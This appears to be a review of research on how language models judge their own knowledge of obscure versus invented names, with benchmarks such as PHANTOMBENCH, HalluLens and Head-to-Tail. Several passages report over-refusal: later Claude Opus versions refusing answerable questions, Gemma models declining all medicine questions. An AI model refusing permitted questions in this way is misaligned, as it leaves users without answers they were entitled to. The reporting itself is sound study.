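The defence is stronger than one might expect. In the example, a user who knows only that 36% of guesses are right has 0.94 bits of uncertainty about whether each one is right. On average, the yes-or-no reply removes 0.34 bits and the percentages remove 0.37, so the reply conveys about nine-tenths as much information as the percentages. But with a hidden threshold of 80%, it would convey less than two-thirds as much.

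These figures assume that the user knows how often each kind of reply is right. That is reasonable when the question includes the threshold, as in the grading rule in the previous section. In an ordinary chat the threshold is hidden, and it can change with the model, the wording or the role the model is playing, so the user can't tell whether a plain answer is 55% or 95% likely to be right.

Another problem with the defence is that "not familiar" describes whether the model recognises the name, not how confident it is in an answer. A model may not recognise Brennock Dosing but still be 70% sure, from the word "Dosing", that the firm makes dosing equipment. It may also recognise the Ostrel 3 drill but have almost no idea what it weighs. A yes-or-no reply about recognition conveys confidence in the answer only when the model is confident about names it recognises and unsure about those it doesn't.

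Some researchers ask models for a rating that is finer than yes or no but coarser than a percentage. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues had models grade their own knowledge of thousands of real bacteria as limited, intermediate or extensive, and compared the grades with the number of Google results for each species. They also tested invented species, with a further option for having no information. Grades that rise with web coverage are a good sign, but the comparison doesn't test calibration, because it doesn't check whether a model that claims extensive knowledge gets its facts right.

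### Sensitivity and caution

A model that often replies "not familiar" may be good at detecting which names it can't identify, or it may just have a low threshold for giving that reply. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two possibilities.

Imagine that each name produces a familiarity score inside the model, and that the model claims to know the name when the score passes a threshold. Real but rare names score somewhat higher on average than invented ones, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher c means more caution. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

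d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of real names the model labels as known, and F is the share of invented names it labels as known. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 20% becomes −0.84. A model that labels 60% of real rare names and 20% of invented ones as known has a d′ of 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1.

| Real names claimed | Invented names claimed | Sensitivity (d′) | Caution (c) |
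|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 9% | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 9% | 1.6 | 0.54 |

The model in the second row fabricates less than the one in the first, so it would score better on a test that used only invented names. But it also fails to acknowledge 60% of the real names, compared with 40% for the first model. It is no better at telling real names from invented ones, and only has a higher threshold for accepting a name. The model in the third row is better at telling them apart, since it accepts as many real names as the first and as few invented ones as the second.

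The formulas assume that both curves have the same width. Cacioli measured the curves for right and wrong answers in four small open models and found that the widths often differed. If the widths also differ for real and invented names, a model's d′ will shift somewhat with its threshold, and small differences in d′ mean little.

Dong and colleagues applied the theory to decisions about whether to act. In a test of deciding when to call a software tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it most of the time. In a second test, 44 open models judged whether an action was wise, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family. Caution depended more on the particular model. Of two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, one leaned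 towards caution and the other away from it.

The researchers then made four models less cautious. They steered the internal activity of a copy of each model towards acting, then trained the original to imitate the copy. Sensitivity did not change significantly. If recognition of names works the same way, an update could make a chatbot say "not familiar" far more often without changing what it knows. The wording of a test can have a similar effect. In four of the 16 models tested, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "No", which would also distort replies to "Do you know this company?"

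Benchmarks sometimes use the word "calibration" for what is partly caution. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) told models to answer hard factual questions only if confident. Their hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model got wrong, got partly right or declined. They credit models with low rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, with strong calibration. Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, but it was right on 16% of all questions and wrong on about 22%. Its answers were therefore wrong more often than right, even though it had been told to answer only if confident. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would rank fourth of 36 on their main index.

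### Hard cases

A model can be calibrated and recognise nothing. Suppose it is asked when each of 500 firms was founded. For each firm, it picks a year at random from 500 equally likely ones and states a confidence of 0.2%. On average it will be right once, as its confidence implies, but it would answer the same way about an invented firm. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives a similar example of a forecaster who states the annual average chance of rain every day and is calibrated but not useful.

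A model can also recognise an entity but be badly calibrated about it. Asked for the weight of the Ostrel 3, it might correctly treat the name as familiar but give the weight of the older Ostrel 2 with 95% confidence. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. Models were right 45% of the time when they chose a little-known name and 3% of the time when they chose a popular one, but their confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. Because 3% is far below chance, the popular options were probably wrong in most of the questions, but well-calibrated models would still have been less confident when choosing them. When the right answer was "None of the above", the models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

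The third case is a reply that contradicts itself, such as "I'm not familiar with Brennock Dosing, but it makes metering pumps for small dairies." One such reply doesn't show that the disclaimer was wrong, since the model may have guessed well. Whether these disclaimers are justified depends on how often the descriptions that follow them are right. If 5 in 100 are right, the disclaimer is fair, but if 70 in 100 are, the models are underconfident and users are discarding good information. The word "Dosing" suggests pumps but not dairies, so a model that mentions dairies in attempt after attempt has probably stored something about the firm, and the disclaimer may come from training that made it quick to decline.

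### The theorem of Kalai and Vempala

The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* seems to imply that an honest model can't avoid making things up. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved something narrower, which depends on five premises:

1. The training documents are independent samples from a fixed body of text. Each contains at most one fact of the kind in question, and all these facts are true.
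2. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that the ones in the training text give no clue to the others. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday.
3. Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. A lunch has one true description and a huge number of false ones.
4. Among statements missing from the training text, none is much more likely to be true than the rest.
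5. The model is calibrated as a generator of text. Taken together, the statements it writes with a given probability turn up in real text about that often.

The proof relies on Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the training text contains a million statements about lunches, and 200,000 of them appear exactly once. A statement picked at random has a 20% chance of appearing nowhere else in the collection. The next statement written comes from the same source, so it also has about a 20% chance of being new to the collection.

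By premise 5, the model must therefore devote about 20% of its output to statements it has never seen. By premises 2 and 4, it can't tell which of those are true. By premise 3, nearly all of them are false. So about 20% of what it writes about lunches will be false. In at least 99% of cases:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny for lunches but not for every kind of fact. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the formula gives a minimum error rate below zero, which is no guarantee at all. OpenAI's 2025 preprint has a version that covers questions and "I don't know" replies, and it replaces the term with 2/364. With the same 20% and a billion training examples, that version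 gives a minimum error rate for birthdays of about 19%, minus any miscalibration.

The lower bound on the error rate can't be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that usually repeats facts it has seen and otherwise picks unseen statements at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is no higher than the share of facts seen only once.

*Innovation* (2026) separates the theorem's claim that a calibrated model must make some errors from its claim that the model makes them at roughly the rate at which new facts turn up. The second claim needs stronger support, because real facts are rarely as patternless as premises 2 and 4 require. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the theorem empirically and could not turn it into an exact equation, because the weight of each term varied considerably with the model and the data. The paper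 relies only on the general relationship between facts seen once, miscalibration and hallucination.

The usual reply to the theorem is that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it breaks premise 5 because its output doesn't resemble ordinary text, in which people rarely write that they don't know something. The preprint concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

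This reply is correct, and it shows that "calibrated" has two meanings here. Premise 5 concerns how often a model writes each statement, and a chatbot that declines questions about unseen facts violates it. The same chatbot can be perfectly calibrated in its stated confidence, if the answers it marks 80% are right 80% of the time. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that a model must choose between honest probabilities and avoiding falsehoods. Abstaining does reduce coverage, because the system with the database cannot answer questions about any firm that the database omits.

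### Asking a model whether it knows

Research on asking language models what they know largely began with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and introduced two measures. For P(True), the model proposes an answer, such as "metering pumps", then gives the probability that this answer is true. For P(IK), short for "I know", the model estimates the probability that it can answer the question before proposing an answer.

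The largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made its calibration much worse. P(True) was poorly calibrated at first, but adding worked examples to the prompt improved it. P(True) also separated right from wrong answers better when the prompt included several of the model's own attempts at the question.

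P(IK) is closer to recognition, but it required extra training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, its predictions were well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.86. On other tasks, the model tended to underestimate its own ability, and AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.61 for guessing the last word of a passage. Training on a wider range of tasks raised the last-word score to 0.85. A model that has learned to predict its own success on trivia may therefore misjudge how much it knows about small manufacturers, unless its training includes questions about them.

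### Stated confidence on rare facts

Most later studies ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which can work well on ordinary trivia. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 questions. Stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek, although these figures rest on only eight and nine errors. Rewording the request for confidence moved 4 to 9% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 80%.

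Confidence becomes less reliable as questions get harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The models were underconfident on easy tests and overconfident on hard ones. When they had to predict a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence but had only about a 10% chance of being right. People show the same pattern, and a simple explanation is that confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does. Questions about obscure firms are hard, so if this explanation is right, models should be most overconfident about them. A survey by Badhe and colleagues also reports that errors increase as facts become less popular, but confidence doesn't fall in proportion.

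The study closest to companies and products is Ravikumar (2026), *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* Ravikumar gave four models a person's past choices and asked them to recommend ten more items and state their confidence. Ravikumar then checked whether each item was in a catalogue of 62,000 films, 150,000 local businesses from Yelp, or 890,000 toys from Amazon. Across the 12 combinations of model and catalogue, average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, while the share of items in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

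The mismatch was worst for people with less popular tastes. For people who bought popular toys, 52% of Mistral Large's recommendations were in the toy catalogue, compared with 28% for the others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 50% and 40%. The models' confidence hardly differed between the two groups. Discarding the least confident recommendations barely helped, cutting the share missing from the catalogue by at most 1.65 percentage points.

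Despite these results, the models may still have been able to judge what exists. Ravikumar suggests they treated the request for confidence as a question about how good the recommendation was. A real toy can also be missing from Amazon's list, and the automatic check was wrong about roughly a fifth of the toys in a sample checked by hand. Even so, a shopper who saw "80% confident" beside a product would probably take it to mean the product exists.

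A model's stated confidence can be far too high and still help rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. On ultra-rare diseases, Jiang and colleagues found severe overconfidence in the small models, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from near chance to 0.90. A developer could correct the confidence scores of a model near 0.90 by comparing them with past results, because its right answers already tend to have higher scores. This correction would not help with a model near chance.

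Newer models are still often confident when they are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of their 167 wrong answers, 72% came with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100, and 9% with less than 50. OpenAI's model stated a confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time, whereas Anthropic's was close to calibrated unless the evidence was buried. No model abstained, but the test gave no credit for abstaining. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

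A model may also be biased towards its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, and that they were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" about its description of Brennock Dosing is therefore a weak check.

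Training can make a model's stated confidence much more informative. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training raised the correlation between a model's confidence and its success rate on each question from 0.18 to 0.52. When the model stated at least 70% confidence, it was right 24% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. The trained model was still overconfident when it stated between 50% and 70% confidence, as it was right 38% of the time. The questions came from general factual datasets, so whether the improvement would carry over to firms with a handful of mentions remains untested.

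## Whether a model can tell a rare entity from an invented one

Suppose a model is asked whether it recognises each of 100 small firms, and it answers yes for 60. It may recognise all 60, or it may answer yes to most names. A control set of invented names helps to distinguish these cases. If the model also answers yes for 55 of 100 invented firms, most of its yes answers for the real firms don't reflect recognition. If it answers yes for only 5, most of them probably do. The test still needs real names, because a model that answers no to invented names may also answer no to real ones.

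Comparing rare names with invented ones is fair only if the invented names look like the real ones. A model could reject "Zqwv Pumps" for its spelling even if it had no information about which firms exist. It is also hard to be sure that a plausible invented name is unused.

### Building 62,411 names

Jung and Gonen addressed both problems with PHANTOMBENCH, which contains 36,901 invented terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 invented names of events, places and creative works. They made each name by joining a common pattern from real names, such as "Battle for", to a rarer word or phrase from the same category, which gave "Battle for Wagner". They made each term by replacing half the words in a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry".

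The researchers then searched for every candidate in Dolma, a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, using four styles of capitalisation, and discarded any that appeared even once. Two people rated a sample of the remaining names alongside rare real ones. The invented terms seemed about as plausible and specific as the real terms, but the invented entities scored 2.6 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 3.6 for the real entities. Some invented entities also read oddly, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital", so a model might reject them for their wording.

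The check against Dolma can't prove that something doesn't exist, because the corpus ends in 2023 and omits much that was never on the web. The benchmark also has no category for companies, so it offers only indirect evidence about firms like Brennock Dosing. Jung and Gonen removed people's names for privacy reasons.

Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six of them on the full benchmark and the rest on samples of roughly 700 to 1,200 names. Their main questions were whether the thing existed, what it meant, when it began or took place, and where. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each reply was an abstention. In a check on 120 replies, it agreed with four human judges at least as well as they agreed with one another.

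This benchmark defines abstention more broadly than this report has so far, also counting flat denials such as "No, that is not a real term". Its results therefore show how often models avoid treating made-up things as real, but not how often they admit ignorance.

Among the six main models, Gemma 3 12B treated made-up things as real in 73.3% of its replies and Mistral 7B in 33.9%, compared with 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models that made this mistake least often also tended to abstain more often on common, real things.

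Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. When asked where an invented entity was or took place, Qwen 3 14B gave an answer 16% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter version 43% of the time. Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B failed 47% of the time and its general-purpose counterpart 90%. On invented legal terms, the specialist SaulLM 7B failed 90% of the time and its general-purpose counterpart 64%.

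### How the question changes the reply

The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of model. The table shows the percentage of replies that treated an invented thing as real.

| Model | Term: does it exist? | Term: what does it mean? | Term: when did it begin? | Entity: does it exist? | Entity: what is it? | Entity: when was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 29 | 33 |
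| GPT-OSS 20B (low thinking effort) | 4 | 55 | 55 | 5 | 62 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 48 | 86 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

For invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain on 2.8% of questions about existence but 35% of questions about meaning. For invented entities, the two rates were similar, at 29.3% and 28.6%.

Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to invent an answer when a question presupposes that the thing exists. This can't be the whole explanation, because "When was it first identified?" presupposes existence just as much, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever gave a date for an invented term. Jung and Gonen also suggest that a date question permits fewer acceptable answers, whereas many explanations could pass as a meaning.

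Invented terms also contain clues to a possible meaning. "Levamisole dermatitis" combines the name of a real drug with the word for inflamed skin, so a model that explains it as a skin reaction to the drug is interpreting the name reasonably. The benchmark still counts this explanation as a hallucination. "Octave of Florian", an invented holiday, contains fewer clues. This difference may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a gap only for terms, though it doesn't explain the large gap for entities in GPT-OSS. Company names often resemble both kinds. In "Brennock Dosing", only the second word has a meaning that a model can use.

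Thinking for longer seemed to help GPT-OSS, but the comparison is weak because many medium-effort replies hit the length limit before they were finished. Among finished replies, the model gave a meaning for invented terms 55% of the time at low effort and 41% at medium effort. It finished nearly all its replies at low effort, but at medium effort it finished 80% of those about the terms' meaning and only 25% of those about their place of origin.

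Users can also invite the model to admit that it doesn't know. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of 42,845 generated replies, found that prompts permitting abstention reduced fabricated citations for every type of topic, and most of all for obscure but real ones. Adding "say so if you don't know this company" should therefore reduce fabrication. But if the model declines instead, it will also say more often that it doesn't recognise firms that exist.

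### Invented names as a stand-in for rare ones

Jung and Gonen also asked about real things, both common ones with at least 500 matches in Dolma and rare ones with at most 15. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept. Rates for invented things correlated at 0.755 with rates for rare things, but at only 0.322 with rates for common ones. They conclude that researchers can use invented names as a proxy for rare ones, which are harder to collect and check.

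The correlation supports that use, but it doesn't show that models can't tell the two apart. If models abstained exactly 20 percentage points more often on invented things than on rare ones in all 64 combinations, the correlation would be 1, yet abstention would still be some evidence that a thing was invented. A user needs both abstention rates to work out what a reply implies.

Jung and Gonen also sorted the abstentions into five kinds. Here they are applied to Brennock Dosing:

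| Kind of abstention | Example |
|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | "I don't have information about Brennock Dosing." |
| Suggesting an alternative | "You may be thinking of Brennock, the whisky distillery." |
| Asking for context | "Where did you come across this name?" |
| Breaking down the name | "The name suggests a firm that makes dosing equipment." |
| Presuming existence | "Brennock Dosing doesn't have a single founding date." |

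Most models used these kinds in similar proportions for rare and invented things. The fourth kind is easy to mistake for knowledge. The guess about Brennock Dosing happens to be right, but a model would make the same guess about an invented firm called Tarvane Dosing.

Jung and Gonen found a false statement in about 17% of the abstentions they inspected. Users may be less likely to check such a statement when it follows an honest-sounding disclaimer. For example, when asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not seem to be a well-documented event of that name. It then added that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

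### Invented businesses and products

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) covers the categories that PHANTOMBENCH lacks. The researchers used language models to invent three sets of names, each with 300 businesses, 300 events and 50 product brands. Models often recognise that names they made up don't exist, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. The researchers kept only names that a web search didn't find. The questions asked about, for example, a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse and a printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand. A separate test used 8,000 invented names of species and medicines, made by mixing words from real names and checked against large databases.

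Llama 3.1 405B treated 2.3% of the invented businesses, events and brands as real, the lowest rate of the 13 models. The rate was 10.4% for Claude 3 Haiku, 18.7% for GPT-4o and 78.0% for Mistral 7B. These models are now old, so the differences between them are more informative than the rates themselves. Llama's low rate partly reflects general caution, since it also declined to answer 57% of a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia.

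All 13 models accepted invented species and medicines more often than invented businesses, events and brands, probably because a Latin name indicates what sort of thing to describe. (One passage in the paper states the opposite, but its figures clearly show this pattern.) GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the invented species and medicines, compared with 18.7% of the invented businesses, events and brands. One Claude model described the invented *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then wrote that this was about all it could confidently provide. The Gemma models accepted no invented medicines, but only because they declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented.

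Models were most likely to treat invented businesses and events as real when these were set in moderately well-known places, according to the paper's appendix. Bang and colleagues suggest that a model can detect its lack of information about obscure places and has enough information about famous ones to detect that a name is missing. For places in between, it is less able to gauge how much information it has and is more likely to invent an answer.

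A more recent test had better results. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measured how strongly Llama 3.3 70B believed in the existence of real, fictional and made-up entities, including an invented firm called Delvary Systems. The model misjudged 4 of 51 made-up entities and none of the 50 real ones. The perfect score on real entities suggests that few of them were as obscure as Brennock Dosing.

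*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses invented names to find the lowest score a measure of recognition can give. Its grader gives credit only for facts it can verify, so a model gains nothing by making up a career for an invented founder. Invented people and papers scored 0.02 or less. A higher score for a real founder is therefore evidence that the model recognises them.

The invented businesses in *HalluLens* had no web presence, but *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment* (Makosiewicz, 2025) tested an invented business that had a website. Makosiewicz, who works for the marketing software company Ahrefs, made up a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei and asked eight AI products 56 questions containing false premises, such as a celebrity endorsement. In the first round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept replying that the brand didn't exist. Perplexity sometimes confused it with the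 phone maker Xiaomi, and Copilot gave reasons for nonexistent praise of the paperweights on X.

Claude's denials were correct, but a genuine start-up with a new website might have received the same reply. The test doesn't give a reliable error rate for each product, because it involved only one brand and relied on leading questions, several of which Search Engine Journal lists in a critique. Some of the products could also search the web.

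### Two direct comparisons

Few studies ask models the same questions about obscure real things and invented ones, and two that do reached different results. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, compared invented artworks and research papers with little-known real ones, using 50 questions for each group. The real artworks had been in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the invented works and hallucinated more about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works leave some trace in a model's training, which makes the model more likely to guess, while invented works leave none.

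In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) found no such difference for Polish athletes. Brzezinka asked Gemma-4-12B who each athlete was, five times per name. The model declined to answer all five times for 7 of 42 famous athletes, 28 of 42 obscure ones and 24 of 42 invented ones. The gap of four names between obscure and invented athletes could easily be chance.

The same study measured the internal activity of four Bielik models. This activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every category. It separated obscure names from invented ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, and even that separation may come partly from how the names look. Brzezinka concludes that the signal tracks familiarity rather than existence and should not be used to decide whether an unfamiliar name is real.

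The two results may differ because the training text contained more about the papers than about the athletes. A paper with 40 citations appears in 40 reference lists, while a lower-league athlete may hardly appear at all. Brennock Dosing is closer to the athlete in how much has been written about it.

### "The model has not heard of it, so it is not real"

Suppose a buyer has a list of 1,000 supplier names, of which 900 are real and 100 are invented. The chatbot replies "not familiar" for 70% of the real names and 85% of the invented ones, which is 630 real names and 85 invented ones. Of those 715 names, 88% are real, so the reply lowers the chance that a supplier exists only slightly, from 90% to 88%.

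The general formula is:

chance real after the reply = (r × a) ÷ (r × a + (1 − r) × b)

In the formula, r is the share of names that are real, a is the share of real names that get the reply, and b is the share of invented names that get it. The reply is informative only if a and b are far apart. The first four rows of the table use hypothetical figures. The last two take a and b from Gemma-4-12B's replies about Polish athletes and assume that 90% of the names are real.

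| Names asked about | "Not familiar" if real | "Not familiar" if invented | Chance real before | Chance real after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small suppliers | 70% | 85% | 90% | 88% |
| Small suppliers, with a model better at telling them apart | 40% | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| Firms that would be famous if real | 2% | 85% | 90% | 17% |
| Small suppliers from a doubtful list | 70% | 85% | 50% | 45% |
| Obscure athletes | 67% | 57% | 90% | 91% |
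| Famous athletes | 17% | 57% | 90% | 72% |

A model's failure to recognise a name is the strongest evidence that something was invented when the thing would be famous if it existed. If a model has never heard of a company said to be among the largest in Germany, there is good reason to doubt the claim, unless the company changed its name after the training cutoff. But a model can be expected not to know a twelve-person pump maker, so its ignorance is little evidence that the company doesn't exist.

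It also matters how likely the name was to be real before the buyer asked the model. A name on a delivery van or a paid invoice is very likely to be real, so weak evidence like "not familiar" should hardly change the buyer's mind. A name that another chatbot recommended is more doubtful, and after the same answer the buyer may think the firm probably doesn't exist, but mainly because of where the name came from.

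Asking a second model adds little. If its replies were independent of the first model's and had the same rates, two "not familiar" replies would lower the chance that the firm is real from 90% to 86%. But Kandpal and colleagues found that different training corpora tend to lack the same facts. The second model will therefore often fail to recognise the same real firms, so its reply should lower the chance by less than if the replies were independent.

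A claim to know the firm is slightly more informative. In the first example, the chatbot claims to know 270 real firms and 15 invented ones, so 95% of the firms it claims to know are real. That figure measures only whether the firms exist, and the chatbot may still describe a real pump maker as a software company.

A model asked about Brennock Dosing might reply "There is no company called Brennock Dosing" or "I'm not familiar with it." Whether the denial is stronger evidence that the company doesn't exist depends on how often models give each reply about real and invented firms. PHANTOMBENCH doesn't measure these rates separately, because it counts both replies as abstentions. Until a study does, a buyer has little reason to give the denial more weight just because it sounds more certain.

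## What factual-recall benchmarks show about rare entities

A factual-recall benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that tests what a model can recall from its weights. Several of these benchmarks sort their entities by popularity, so the results show how obscure an entity can be before the model no longer knows the answer, and whether it then guesses or declines to answer.

### The first graded tests

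PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues published in 2023, measures an entity's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Li reports that Mallen and colleagues confirmed that models are unreliable on less popular facts, even where looking up the answer works. Researchers still use the rarest entities in the set. *KARLA* (2026), for example, tests models on 1,399 with fewer than 100 Wikipedia views a week. It counts an answer as right if the expected words appear anywhere in the output, so "I don't know" and a confidently invented answer both score zero. Scored this way, PopQA measures how much a model can recall but not how often it declines to answer.

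Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,171 questions for *Head-to-Tail*, covering films, books, academic work and general topics. They measured popularity by votes for films, ratings for books, citations for papers, and the number of recorded facts for entities in DBpedia. They ranked the entities in each database and divided them into head, torso and tail groups, each with a third of the total popularity. On the film site IMDb, the head contained 767 titles, the torso 4,113, and the tail the remaining 7.5 million.

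The prompt included an instruction to answer "unsure" when not confident, with an example. The table shows percentages for four models. The ChatGPT and LLaMA figures come from an earlier version of *Head-to-Tail* (2023), and the "unsure" columns show the percentage left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Model | Head: right | Head: wrong | Head: unsure | Tail: right | Tail: wrong | Tail: unsure |
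|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 29.4 | 17.2 | 53.4 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA 33B | 26.0 | 72.8 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 88.6 | 2.6 |

All four models answered roughly half as many questions correctly in the tail as in the head, or fewer. They differed much more in how they handled the questions they didn't get right. ChatGPT and LLaMA 33B were almost equally accurate in the tail, but ChatGPT answered "unsure" 80% of the time and LLaMA 2.6%. LLaMA had received no post-training, and Sun and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning explain such differences.

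GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about rare (tail) entities than about popular (head) ones because it declined to answer many more of the questions about rare entities. Of the questions it answered, it got 63% right for popular entities and 54% for rare ones. Without the option to decline, the gap would probably have been much wider.

Rarity does not explain all the errors. Even on the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4 was right only 46% of the time. Some questions, such as which Cambridge college is the sister of Trinity College, Oxford, were hard for other reasons. Others involved shared names. GPT-4 made a namesake substitution when asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. It named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods, even though the question included the year.

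Sun and colleagues also ranked the attributes they asked about by how often each appears in DBpedia. An attribute's rarity affected accuracy much less than an entity's rarity did. GPT-4 correctly answered 42.9% of questions about common attributes and 36.8% of those about rare ones, while ChatGPT did slightly better on the rare ones. They suggest the effect was smaller partly because databases tend to record unusual attributes mainly for popular entities.

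A year later, *CRAG* (2024) found the same decline with a newer model and different questions. GPT-4 Turbo's truthfulness score was 21% for head entities, 11% for torso entities and 8% for tail entities.

### Newer models on obscure facts

Li's test, which has seven tiers of obscurity, is the closest to a current version of these tests. GPT-5.5 averaged 82.6% correct across the tiers, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 80.5%. In the second-hardest tier, GPT-5.5 scored 67%, GPT-5 scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20%.

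These differences partly reflect how often models refuse to answer, as well as what they know. Claude Opus's score rose from 51.1% in version 4 to 73.5% in version 4.6, then fell to 67.6% in 4.7 and 61.9% in 4.8. Li attributes the fall mainly to later versions refusing more often, and estimates that the questions a model refuses but could have answered can amount to tens of percentage points.

Li compared models with and without thinking in 30 pairs. Thinking raised accuracy in 18 of them, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. The benefit was greatest in the middle difficulty tiers and disappeared in the hardest one, where there may be few stored facts to retrieve.

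All of these tests put a specific question to the model. A person who has just come across a company is more likely to ask what the model knows about it. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested 20 models in this way in September and October 2026. They took a random sample of Wikipedia articles and had each model list facts about the subject. They compared these with the article and up to 20 other web pages, and computed two measures:

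precision = statements that the pages support ÷ all statements the model made

recall = facts on the pages that the model stated ÷ all facts on the pages

GPT-5.4 had the best overall balance, with 67% precision and 26% recall. GPT-5 Nano was more selective, with 83% precision and 9% recall. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall of any model, 35%, but the pages supported only 39% of its statements.

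Giordano and Razniewski conclude that models are limited more by what they omit than by what they get wrong. The scores support this, but low recall doesn't prove that a model lacks the facts, because it may leave out a fact that it would give if asked. Some of the statements that lower precision may also be true, since a statement counts against the model if none of the collected pages mentions it. A 20-page collection held only 55% of the information in a 50-page one.

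### SimpleQA and its cleaned version

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 because models had become too good at older trivia sets. Its questions mostly concern niche facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the answers were wrong and many of the questions were near-duplicates. For example, 119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that had learned one list of founding dates would have scored almost three percentage points higher.

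They reduced the set to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, balancing the topics and checking the answers against other sources. They also dropped questions that three leading models of the time all answered correctly.

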